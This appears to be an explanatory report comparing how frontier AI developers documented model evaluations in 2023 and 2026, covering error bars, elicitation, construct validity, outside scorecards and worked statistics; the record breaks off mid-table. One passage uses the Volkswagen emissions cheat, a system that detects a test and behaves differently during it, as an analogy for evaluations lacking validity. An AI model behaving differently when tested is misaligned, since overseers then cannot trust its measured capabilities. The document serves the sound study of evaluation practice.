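# Did calls for a science of AI evaluation change what frontier developers publish? Model reports of 2023 and 2026 compared

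## What critics asked for, and which reports are compared

A model report is the document an AI developer publishes with a new model. It describes what the model can do, how the developer tested it and which risks the tests revealed. Companies also call it a system card, model card or technical report. The developer's own staff write it, usually in a hurry. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for such reports, describes how commercial schedules put in-house teams and outside testers under intense time pressure as they run and review the tests.

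Several developers have policies that require added safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability, and they use these reports to argue whether a model has reached it. The commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also include tests for dangerous capabilities. Governments and outside researchers read the reports to judge whether a developer is too careless or too cautious. A wrong judgement is hard to reverse if anyone can download the model. Reed (2025) adds that the reports help to build public trust and let third parties review the methods of a science that is still developing.

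Whether AI evaluation is a science yet is disputed. Model reports look like scientific papers, with tables, charts and appendices. Since early 2024, several researchers, including some who work for the developers, have asked for the reports to be scientific in substance as well.

### The vocabulary of testing

Suppose a driving school publishes its own account of how well a learner drives. The theory paper, with 50 fixed questions and a marking key, is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It lets the school compare one learner with another. An evaluation is any planned test of what someone or something can do or tends to do, so the theory paper and the road test are both evaluations. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, defined evaluation more formally in comments to the US standards agency NIST as “the systematic measurement of properties in AI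 systems”.

Suppose the learner gets 40 of the 50 questions right. Another 50 questions from the same syllabus would have produced a slightly different mark. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured average and the average that endless repetition would give, and here it is nearly 6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval, roughly the score plus or minus two standard errors, is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions. The learner's 80% therefore has an interval from about 69% to 91%, and a classmate who scores 86% has not shown that he is better.

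Elicitation is everything a tester does to draw out a model's best performance. It covers the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts, the limits on time and tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), and the removal of refusals. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal does not show whether the model could have done the task. Testers get around this by using a helpful-only model, a version without the refusal training.

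The construct is the property that the testers want to measure, in this case safe driving. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the mark as a measure of that property. A theory test that mostly tests memory for road signs has little of it. The marks of experienced drivers on the same test would be a human baseline. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous capability at which an AI developer's own policy requires added safeguards. For the driving school, it would be 120 km/h if any learner able to hold that speed had to carry extra insurance. A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's tests, like an examiner who does not work for the school.

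The analogy fails in one respect, because learners want to pass, while a low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation is convenient for the company. These evaluations test whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Careless testing also produces low scores. Much of what the critics ask for follows from these two facts.

### The calls, 2024 to 2025

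Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’*, a blog post of 22 January 2024, named the demand. Apollo Research argued that a company may go to court over a test result that can keep its product off the market, and did not think current evaluations could withstand such scrutiny. Its main evidence was that scores change easily. In one experiment it cited, small changes to prompt formatting shifted the accuracy of open-source models by up to 76 percentage points. Anthropic had reported shifts of about 5 points from changes as slight as an extra space before the answer.

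The post also describes the difficulty of finding a model's upper limits. Testers looking for danger want to know the most a model can do, but better prompting keeps raising the scores. Google's Gemini Ultra scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, a widely used benchmark of exam questions, with one prompting technique and lower with another. Days later, Microsoft researchers published a third technique and a new record. Apollo Research contrasted this with the testing of shoes, which manufacturers bend repeatedly to assess material fatigue, and of aircraft, which are tested under varying temperature and humidity.

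The post also used aviation to show how a field matures. The first pioneers just wanted to get off the ground. Aviation then had informal norms between the 1920s and 1950s, and statistical safety standards after about 1960. Apollo Research argued that testers in a field that mature could answer six questions. What exactly does the evaluation measure? How much of the range of possible inputs does it cover? Do the results hold in other conditions? Does a rerun give the same result? Can the testers put a probability on a bad outcome? How well do results on current systems predict results on future ones?

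The aircraft comparison makes the prospects look somewhat better than they are. An aircraft maker has to show that a plane flies safely within a known range of speeds, loads and weather. Someone who wants to rule out a dangerous capability has to show that no user, with any prompt or tool, will get a model past a certain point. That is a much larger claim, and perhaps not one that testing alone can establish. The post also describes itself as a call for action that outlines no solution. It says that funders and the large AI companies should pay for research, and that academics and lawmakers should talk to each other early. It does not call for developers to include anything specific in their model reports.

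Within weeks, the newsletter *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024) replied, welcoming the initiative and its overall message but adding comments on "culture, history, and reinventing the wheel". There was older work to draw on. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, treats any score as a claim about a property that nobody can observe directly, and finds the methods for testing such claims in a century of psychometrics (the measurement of mental abilities) and educational testing. AI researchers had also been working on the problem. Five months before Apollo Research's post, Orallo and Schellaert (2023), in *2023 August "AI Evaluation" Digest*, recommended a paper on how to infer a system's capabilities from its performance across tasks.

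Apollo Research did credit earlier work on fairness and bias with model cards and auditing frameworks, and it pointed to physics as a discipline to learn from, but it did not mention psychometrics. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) suggests a possible reason. AI evaluation consists of several communities with their own goals, methods and culture, and the “evals” community is only one of them. This history matters for any later claim about influence, because a developer that justifies its constructs carefully in 2026 may have learned to do so from psychometrics rather than from recent critics.

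Gal made a similar appeal in *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (11 March 2024), which opens with the example of Volkswagen. The company's cars detected when they were in a laboratory emissions test and ran clean until it ended, but on the road they emitted nitrogen oxides at 40 times the US limit. The test was precise and repeatable but had no construct validity.

The first call with instructions that a report writer could follow line by line was statistical. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, observed that the literature treated evaluations as contests for the highest number, with the winner in bold and often no check on whether the lead exceeded chance. Miller, who worked at Anthropic, made five recommendations, with formulas from standard statistics for each:

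- Print the standard error beneath each score, and the number of questions beside it.
- Correct the standard error when questions come in related groups, such as several about one passage of text.
- Reduce noise by putting each question to the model several times, or by using the probabilities that the model assigns to possible answers.
- Compare two models question by question, since both will find many of the same questions hard.
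- Work out beforehand whether the test has enough questions to detect the difference of interest.

Miller noted that Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models was a recent exception to the general neglect, since it gave simple confidence intervals for some evaluations. At least one developer had therefore started reporting error bars before the best-known call for them.

Weidinger, Raji and colleagues asked for something broader in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (March 2025). They say a science has theories that yield testable hypotheses, instruments whose results are consistent and hold outside the laboratory, and a habit of improving both over time. Their example is the thermometer. Early thermometers disagreed until makers found a reliable liquid, and calibrating them then taught physicists more about temperature. AI benchmarks have had little such refinement;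 researchers build them quickly and expect them to be much less useful within months.

Weidinger and colleagues drew three lessons from the history of cars, aircraft and drugs: measure what matters in real use, keep refining the measures, and build institutions to do the work. Drug regulation illustrates the first. Reports to a US database of adverse events helped doctors discover heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, most often in young men, and regulators responded by issuing a warning and adjusting dosage advice. The equivalent for AI would be to check a benchmark against what happens after release. If generated code runs correctly but users keep misunderstanding it, the next benchmark should test whether people can read it. According to a survey that Weidinger and colleagues cite, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations by December 2023 took any account of how people interact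 with the system.

Miller deliberately took no position on which benchmarks are worth running and showed how to report the uncertainty in any benchmark's results. Weidinger and colleagues, by contrast, doubt that fixed benchmarks can reveal much about safety in use, however narrow the error bars. Both can be right, and a report could follow all of Miller's advice without addressing Weidinger and colleagues' objection.

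STREAM, published in August 2025, is the most detailed of the calls and the only one written as a checklist for model reports. McCaslin and colleagues, who came from organisations including METR, SecureBio, GovAI and Stanford, consulted 23 experts, some from the AI companies themselves. The standard covers benchmarks for chemical and biological capabilities and has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | Examples of what a report should give |
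|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The capability and threat in question; a sample question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number of questions; who wrote the answer key; how far graders agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Model version; active safeguards; prompts, tools and budgets |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best score; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
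| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human participants were and how they scored, or why there were none |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion; time between results and release |

An evaluation can earn a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. For instance, a confidence interval alone earns half a point for uncertainty, and full credit also requires the number of runs. No evaluation is scored on all 28 criteria, since some apply only to human graders and others only to automated ones.

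STREAM requires developers to put the information in the model report itself, so a human baseline that appears only in the original benchmark paper earns no credit. McCaslin and colleagues wanted outsiders to have all the evidence in one place, partly because developers alter published tests. For its o3 model, for example, OpenAI turned a multiple-choice benchmark of laboratory protocols into open-ended questions. STREAM also lets a developer leave out details of a bioweapons test that would help an attacker, without penalty, if it shows those details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and prints that body's statement in the report.

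### Eleven recommendations

The calls overlap a good deal. Together they make eleven distinct recommendations, under four headings, that a reader can check from a published document. This count excludes recommendations that a reader can't check that way, such as funding for research.

*Statistics*

1. Each score comes with a standard error or confidence interval, and with the number of questions and runs behind it. (Miller; McCaslin and colleagues)
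2. When related questions share a source, the stated uncertainty allows for it. (Miller)
3. A claim that one model outscores another comes with the uncertainty of the difference, from a test with enough questions to detect it. (Miller)

*Elicitation*

4. The report identifies the model version and the safeguards active during the test, including any use of a helpful-only model. (McCaslin and colleagues)
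5. It describes prompts, tools, budgets and number of attempts closely enough for an outsider to judge whether more effort would have raised the score. (McCaslin and colleagues)
6. It gives results under more than one set of conditions. (Apollo Research; McCaslin and colleagues)

*Construct justification*

7. The report names the construct and argues why the test measures it, limits included. (Apollo Research; Weidinger and colleagues; McCaslin and colleagues)
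8. It gives a human baseline with details of the participants, or explains the lack of one and offers another point of comparison. (McCaslin and colleagues)
9. It states which results would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether the developer fixed them before testing. (McCaslin and colleagues)
10. It checks test results against evidence from real use. (Weidinger and colleagues)

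*Third parties*

11. An organisation outside the developer tests the model or reviews the tests, including any details withheld from the public, and the report gives its findings. (McCaslin and colleagues)

The last item is the least settled, because Apollo Research wanted to work with third-party auditors and Weidinger and colleagues wanted stronger institutions, but neither specified what a report should say about outside testing. On this point, STREAM mainly covers confirmation of details that the developer withholds. Extending STREAM's criteria to cyberattacks and other dangers also goes beyond version 1 of the standard, though McCaslin and colleagues expected many of the criteria to carry over.

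### Three verdicts

A recommendation counts as *adopted* if developers follow it for most evaluations in most of the 2026 reports, meaning those of at least three of the five developers. It is *partly adopted* if only some developers follow it, or if they follow it for only some evaluations. It is *rhetorical* if developers endorse it but their reports show no sign of it. The third category is needed because endorsement is easy and common. McCaslin and colleagues quote OpenAI as treating safety “as a science” and Anthropic as treating it “as a systematic science”, and they find similar language from Google DeepMind and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

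All three verdicts concern what developers publish, which is an imperfect guide to how well they run evaluations. McCaslin and colleagues say that a report can meet their standard even if its evaluations are badly flawed, as long as it gives readers enough information to see the flaws. Meta reported error bars for Llama 3, for example, but Miller found that they were likely too narrow for reading-comprehension tests, where the method ignored the grouping of questions, and too wide for some others. A checklist would still have credited Meta for reporting them. The verdicts could also underrate a developer that runs careful tests but publishes little about them, for reasons of security or haste.

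Still, reporting requirements can affect which tests people run, because they need results to report. Weidinger and colleagues point out that the original model card template included a place for results broken down by demographic group, and that this made such breakdowns more common across machine learning.

### The reports

The 2023 set has five reports: OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (with its system card), Google's reports on PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0, Meta's report on Llama 2, and Anthropic's model card for Claude 2.

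The 2026 set has one entry per developer: Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5 from July, OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-6 Astra from September, Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Meta's Safety and Preparedness Report for Muse Spark, and xAI's newest card in the Grok 4 series. If a developer splits its reporting across several documents, as Google may do with a separate safety report, they count as one entry. This is more generous than STREAM's single-document rule, but under that rule some verdicts would depend on the developer's choice of format. Newer reports are included only where they change a finding. A claim that a report omits something requires reading the whole document, including figures and appendices.

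Five American companies cannot represent the whole industry, and the set includes no 2023 report from xAI, so its card can show what the company publishes now but not how its practice has changed. The documents also differ greatly in length and purpose. A longer report has more room to meet a checklist's requirements, but also more evaluations that can fall short of them. All five 2023 reports predate the four main calls, the first of which appeared in January 2024, so they provide a clean baseline. It would be unfair to fault their writers for ignoring advice that nobody had yet given in that form, though the statistics and psychometrics behind it had been available for decades.

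## What outside scorecards found

Four outside groups have scored what developers publish about their tests. None set out to compare 2023 with 2026, and they differ in what they count, who does the scoring, and how much a company can raise its score by answering questions.

### Three reports from spring 2025

The closest comparison is *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025). It used STREAM to check every chemical and biological benchmark in OpenAI's report on o3 (April 2025), Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025). These were among the most detailed reports of the time. Some other companies had published no report on their leading model, or too little to compare, so the results probably make the industry's reporting look better than it was.

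Two analysts assessed each benchmark separately. For every criterion, they recorded their judgement, their reasons, and the supporting passage, table or figure. All three authors then met to settle disagreements, by consensus where they could and by majority vote in a few cases. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams for comment before finalising them. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, only one analyst did the first pass because time ran short. The three had also helped to write STREAM, so they knew the criteria well but were unlikely to conclude that the criteria were the wrong ones.

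STREAM has 23 criteria if each set of alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, is counted once. For 16 of the 23, Reed and colleagues found at least one benchmark in the reports that met the criterion at least partly. For eight of those 16, at least one benchmark met it fully. No benchmark met any of the other seven, even partly.

These figures combine the best of all three reports, and any single benchmark did much worse. OpenAI's open-ended version of ProtocolQA, a benchmark of laboratory protocols, at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, while its long-form questions on biological risk met 8 of 22. Anthropic's best benchmark met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's two best each met 5 of 19.

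The seven unmet criteria include a sample question, a full account of elicitation, and a statement of which results would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic, for example, described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons and the steps in making them, but a reader cannot tell from the description whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure. Developers may worry that publishing questions would help attackers or let the questions end up in training data. Reed and colleagues suggested blacking out the sensitive parts, and thought a single example was far less likely to contaminate training data than a whole benchmark.

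Each report also had something that another lacked. For example, all three companies used some form of the same virology test, but Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for it, while the other two gave experts' scores. Companies could therefore make much of the improvement that Reed and colleagues wanted just by copying each other.

All three reports came out before STREAM, so the comparison is only a baseline. Testing whether STREAM changed anything would require scoring later reports by the same criteria. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time, but they did not measure this. STREAM covers only benchmarks, so companies get no credit for trials with human participants or for having experts try to get dangerous help out of the model.

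### Letter grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on much more than their model reports. The institute, a non-profit organisation that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collects evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, from testing to whistleblowing policies. Seven outside experts give letter grades in the domains they know, weighting the indicators as they see fit, and the results are averages of those grades. The Summer 2026 edition uses evidence up to 3 June from company documents, news reports and a questionnaire, which five of the nine companies answered.

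The risk-assessment domain is the one closest to model reports. Its six indicators are:

- tests for dangerous capabilities
- the explanation of elicitation
- uplift trials, which are controlled experiments on whether a model helps people cause harm
- independent review of the company's evaluations
- outside testing before release
- rewards for people who report flaws

| Company | Model examined | Risk assessment, summer 2026 | Overall, summer 2026 | Overall, winter 2025 |
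|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | Muse Spark | D+ | D+ | D |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | D- | F | D |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen 3.5 Max | F | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | V4 | F | F | D |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | F | F | not graded |

Small differences between these grades mean little. OpenAI scored 2.28 overall, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the institute calls the grade a C+ in one place in its text.

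The evidence sheets given to the experts are more informative. The sheets for the five American companies list tests in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, although xAI's has nothing on whether a model could automate AI research. Those for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral mark every type of danger “Not Mentioned”. Z.ai's sheet records that the company released the same version it had tested, but gives no details of the tests.

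On elicitation, the sheets report that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave their models tools, repeated attempts or extra computing time. For xAI, they mention only that it tested versions without safeguards. The institute's staff took much of the detail on Gemini 3.1 Pro from a separate report on its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro. Google's model card refers readers to that report.

No company had run an uplift trial on the model under review. Anthropic had run two on the previous version, Claude Opus 4.6, so its result partly reflects which model was newest when the institute collected its evidence. All nine companies have the entry “Not Mentioned” for independent review of evaluations.

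The sheets have clear limits as evidence about the quality of tests. They are mostly inventories. One entry on Meta's methods reads “Evaluation design with quantitative benchmarks”, which gives an expert no way to judge whether the design is sound. The grading scale mentions validity and reproducibility, but none of the six indicators covers error bars. The scale also mixes testing with outcomes, since a C stands for both partial assessments and serious harms that are “mostly controlled”. The summary does not always match the evidence. It praises Meta for bug bounties that cover catastrophic risks, but the sheet describes a programme restricted to privacy and security issues.

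### One hundred indicators of transparency

Foundation models are large models with many uses. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much their developers disclose, from training data to economic effects. Researchers at Stanford and several other universities score each company out of 100, using 100 indicators. *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Stanford HAI's announcement of the first edition, reported scores between 12 and 54. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* applied the same indicators about six months later. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used a revised set.

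| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Indicators | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | original | Public information that the team collected |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | original | Reports that companies submitted |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | revised | Company reports for seven, the team's own research for six |

Nine of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition concern evaluation directly. Three cover whether the developer publishes evaluations of the model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. Three more cover whether it publishes the code and prompts that would let outsiders repeat these evaluations. Another covers whether it reports how much the test questions overlap with the training data, because a model that has already seen the questions may remember the answers. The last two cover whether it names the outside parties that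 tested the model before release and those it hired to evaluate the model's risks.

Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish evaluations but often reveal too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed the overlap between its evaluations and its training data. As in the safety index, none of the definitions mentions error bars.

A company's total is a poor guide to how much it discloses about evaluation, because evaluation is worth so few points. The 2025 edition gives IBM 95 points and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI far fewer, but most of the points are for disclosing other information, such as the sources of training data, energy use and the number of users.

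### Missing test settings

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and used software to check which test settings were reported with each result. For an ordinary benchmark, it required only two settings, the temperature (which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words) and the maximum length of the model's answer. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting. Tests of agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) need a few more settings, including the plan and the limits of the test, and those two were missing every time.

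The 96.5% mainly describes how others report scores, so it is weaker evidence against developers than it looks. Most of the records come from sources other than developers, including leaderboards copied from the web and contributions from volunteers. Developers are most often the only source for agent benchmarks, and even there they are the only source in just 15% or so of cases.

A more direct comparison covers 180 cases in which a developer and an outsider both reported a result for the same model and benchmark. On average, outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings and developers gave 0.0%. Part of that gap may come from the database missing settings that developers publish in long reports. The safety index's sheet on Claude Opus 4.7 notes that Anthropic ran a cybersecurity test at the default temperature, so at least one developer does publish such a setting.

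Reuel and colleagues also examined 181 groups of results in which several organisations had measured the same thing. In 94 of them, the scores differed by more than 5%. This threshold doesn't account for chance, and on a 50-question test, three changed answers are enough to cross it. But without the test settings, readers can't tell whether a difference comes from chance or from method.

### Why a score can change when reports do not

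The transparency index kept its criteria constant only once, from 2023 to 2024, and the average score rose by 21 points. But the team also changed how it collected evidence between those years. Companies submitted information they had never published before, on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and Wan and colleagues attribute much of the rise to these disclosures. The new information was mostly about human labour, computing power and usage policies. Several companies simply clarified that they had used no human labour to create training data. Better reporting of evaluations probably contributed little to the rise.

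In 2025 the team raised the bar for several indicators so that disclosures would be useful, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). A company that published exactly what it had published in 2024 could therefore lose points. The list of companies also changed, and the four newcomers, which scored between 14 and 32, lowered the average by more than 8 points. The team compiled the evidence for six companies, including Anthropic, and Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher.

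The conclusion that transparency has deteriorated is therefore weaker than the fall from 58 to 41 suggests, but some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

The safety index is steadier, with 35 of its 37 indicators kept from the Winter 2025 edition. Both new indicators cover current harms, so the risk-assessment indicators all carried over. The panel gained one member and otherwise hardly changed. But an A requires “state-of-the-art evaluations”, so the standard can rise as the field improves, and a company that repeats last year's tests can get a lower grade.

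Overall grades can also fall for reasons unrelated to evaluations. xAI dropped from D to F in the edition that added an indicator for serious incidents, and reviewers criticised the company for the reported use of Grok to make sexual images of minors. For the first time, xAI also failed to answer the questionnaire. The results table gives only overall grades for last winter, so readers cannot tell from it whether any company's risk assessment improved.

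On all four scorecards, a company can do better by disclosing more, without improving its tests. Reed and colleagues point out that a developer could meet some STREAM criteria by looking up the number of questions or the experts' scores in the original benchmark paper. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume official reports are truthful.

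### Where the scorecards disagree

DeepSeek scores higher than xAI on the transparency index, with 32 points to 14, but lower on the safety index for risk assessment, where xAI gets a D- and DeepSeek an F. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, which earns points for transparency, but the institute found no dangerous-capability tests in its documents. xAI publishes some of these tests but scores zero on the transparency index for basic information about its model.

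Anthropic and OpenAI are closer, and the scorecards differ on which is ahead. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic satisfied all but two of the indicators that OpenAI did, as well as others that OpenAI did not. The two exceptions concerned bug bounties and the deletion of user data. The safety index gives both companies a C+ for risk assessment but names OpenAI as the leader, for its wider range of tests and outside testers. Both findings can be correct, since one team counted disclosures and the other judged the breadth of the testing.

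Meta fell in the transparency index but rose in the safety index. By December 2025 it had lost 29 points in the transparency index and ranked last among the six companies that appear in all three editions. By July 2026 it had climbed from sixth to fourth place in the safety index. Timing probably explains the difference. Between those dates, Meta released Muse Spark with a long safety report, which supplied most of the institute's evidence on Meta's testing. If so, Meta does publish more about risk than it did a year ago, though it may still score poorly in the transparency index for withholding much else.

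### Trends that hold up

The best-supported change is that leading developers now publish tests for dangerous capabilities. In October 2023, according to Wan and colleagues, every company on the transparency index was opaque about risks and mitigations. By December 2025, companies tended to publish evaluations of their models' risks. The index's criteria had become stricter by then, which would tend to lower scores, so the new criteria are unlikely to explain the improvement. The change is concentrated in the United States. All five US companies in the safety index report such tests, while none of the other four companies gives details.

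Information about methods has lagged behind. Reed's team found this in spring 2025, Wan's at the end of that year and Reuel's in 2026, each from different evidence. The teams are not entirely independent, because Rishi Bommasani worked on both STREAM and the transparency index, and Kevin Klyman on both the transparency index and Evaluation Cards. People who work together may share ideas about what belongs in a report, but any reader can check whether a report contains a sample question.

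Companies also seem less willing to answer outsiders' questions. Stanford CRFM reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a transparency report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Some of that drop may be due to a different list of companies, but among the nine in both editions, the number that agreed also fell, from nine to seven.

None of the four scorecards used the same criteria to assess how evaluations were reported in both 2023 and 2026. The seven STREAM criteria that no report met in spring 2025 are the closest to a fixed baseline. A 2026 report that meets any of them goes further than the best reports from that spring.

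## Statistical uncertainty in reported scores

A benchmark score is only an estimate, so readers need error bars to judge whether a new model really did better than the old one. The scorecards hardly cover error bars.

### Two kinds of luck

Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from an endless pool of similar questions. Testers want to know the model's average score on the whole pool. The pool is imaginary, since experts write the questions rather than drawing them at random, but assuming it exists lets testers calculate how much a score could vary by chance alone. The calculation cannot show whether the experts happened to write only easy questions.

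Luck enters in two ways. Another draw might have contained more questions that the model finds hard. And because a language model chooses its words partly at random, it may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Miller shows that the two effects add up. With n questions, the variance of the score (the square of its standard error) is:

variance of the score = (variance between questions + average variance within a question) ÷ n

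The first term measures how much the model's long-run success rate differs from question to question, and the second measures how much its score on a single question varies between attempts.

Suppose the questions range evenly from those the model never gets right to those it always does. The first term is then 1/12 and the second 1/6, so two thirds of the variance comes from randomness in the model's answers. Testers can reduce that part by asking each question several times and averaging the scores. Two attempts per question cut the total variance by a third, four by half, and six by five ninths. More attempts can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

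When a model answers each of 300 questions ten times, the 3,000 answers are not independent, and a standard error calculated as if they were will be too small. Miller recommends averaging the ten scores for each question and calculating the standard error from the 300 averages.

Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. At temperature zero, a model always gives its most likely answer. If it used to get a true-or-false question right 60% of the time, it now always gets it right, and if it used to get it right 40% of the time, it now always gets it wrong. In the example with evenly spread questions, the variance within questions disappears, but the variance between them triples to 1/4. The total variance stays the same, and further attempts at each question can no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also change the score itself. In another of Miller's examples,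 the expected score rises from 67% to 75% although the model's knowledge is unchanged.

### From a score to an interval

The standard error of a percentage score follows from a short calculation. Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and let p be the share of right answers in the whole pool. A right answer then lies 1 − p above the average, and a wrong one lies p below it. The variance of a single mark is the average squared distance:

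p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

Adding up n independent marks multiplies the variance by n. Dividing the total by n, to get the average mark, divides the variance by n². The variance of the score is therefore p(1 − p)/n, and its square root is the standard error:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Testers don't know the model's true score, so they use the observed score in its place when calculating the standard error. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions.

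The 95% interval comes from the central limit theorem. The average of many independent marks follows a bell curve, more or less regardless of how the individual marks are distributed, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 (roughly two) standard errors of its centre. If a test gives partial credit, the variance of the marks is usually less than p(1 − p), and the tester should use the actual variance. Meta did not do this for Llama 3, so some of its intervals were too wide.

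### Questions that come in groups

The calculation assumes that each question adds new information. Many benchmarks break that assumption because they include several questions about one passage or the same problem in several languages. A model that misreads a passage will probably get most of the questions about it wrong.

Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences:

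SE (clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

Here s̄ is the average mark, and the sum runs over every pair of different questions in the same group, counted in both orders. A product is positive if the model did better than average on both questions or worse than average on both. When the questions in a group are unrelated, the products tend to cancel, and the result is close to that of the simple formula. If the model always gets a whole group right or a whole group wrong, each group counts as a single question.

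Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three public benchmarks. The standard errors are in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Simple SE | Clustered SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (school maths in many languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

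DROP has about 16 questions per passage, and its true standard error is three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. Its 9,622 questions therefore give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. RACE-H has only about three questions per passage, so correcting for shared passages makes little difference.

### Comparing two models

A score means little until there is another score beside it. If two models took different sets of questions, the standard error of the difference between them is:

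SE (difference) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² )

If they took the same questions, this overstates the uncertainty. Both models will have stumbled over many of the same hard questions, so an unlucky draw lowers both scores and partly cancels out. A paired comparison makes use of this by working with the difference in marks on each question. The result depends on r, the correlation between the two sets of marks:

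SE (paired) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B )

*A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), Anthropic's summary of Miller's paper for general readers, reports that leading models' scores on the same questions in popular benchmarks have correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. If the correlation is 0.5 and the two models' overall scores are equally uncertain, comparing the models question by question halves the variance of the difference without requiring more data.

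Miller illustrates the benefit with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics benchmark but trails by 3.1 on a coding benchmark and by 2.7 on MGSM. Only Galleon's lead in mathematics is hard to explain by luck. That benchmark has 5,000 questions, and the interval for the lead runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points. The coding benchmark has 164 questions and MGSM only 250 groups, and the intervals for both of Dreadnought's leads include zero. Without the intervals, most readers would prefer Dreadnought, because it wins two of the three tests and by larger margins.

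Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a difference that really exists. Testers can calculate it before they begin. To detect a difference d in 80% of cases, while raising a false alarm in only 5% of cases where there is none, they need this many questions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

V is the variance of the question-by-question difference. With a plausible V of 1/9, a test needs 969 questions to detect a gap of 3 points, and Miller recommends writing at least 1,000 for a new benchmark. If the number of questions is fixed, the formula gives the smallest gap that the test can reliably detect. In one of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions can detect a gap of 13.2 points with one attempt per question, or 7.5 points with ten attempts.

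### A three-point lead in virology

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a score of 0.59 on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test's questions are about what went wrong in a laboratory experiment with viruses, or what to do next, and often include an image. Anthropic calls the score an improvement on three other models, including Claude Mythos 5, which scored 0.56.

The published version has 322 questions, according to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks such scores. Anthropic's text does not give the number it used and refers to earlier reports for details of the test. Assume that both models answered all 322 questions once, that each answer was right or wrong, and that the questions were unrelated. The standard errors are then:

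- Opus 5: √(0.59 × 0.41 / 322) = 0.0274
- Mythos 5: √(0.56 × 0.44 / 322) = 0.0277
- the difference, unpaired: √(0.0274² + 0.0277²) = 0.0389

The 3-point lead is smaller than its standard error of 3.9 points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −4.6 to +10.6. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in about 44% of such comparisons.

A paired test would be sharper, but it needs the correlation between the two models' marks, which Anthropic does not give. Anthropic's own range of 0.3 to 0.7 shows what to expect:

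| Correlation | Questions that only one model gets right | SE of the difference (points) | 95% interval for the lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as unpaired) | about 158 | 3.9 | −4.6 to +10.6 |
| 0.3 | about 110 | 3.3 | −3.4 to +9.4 |
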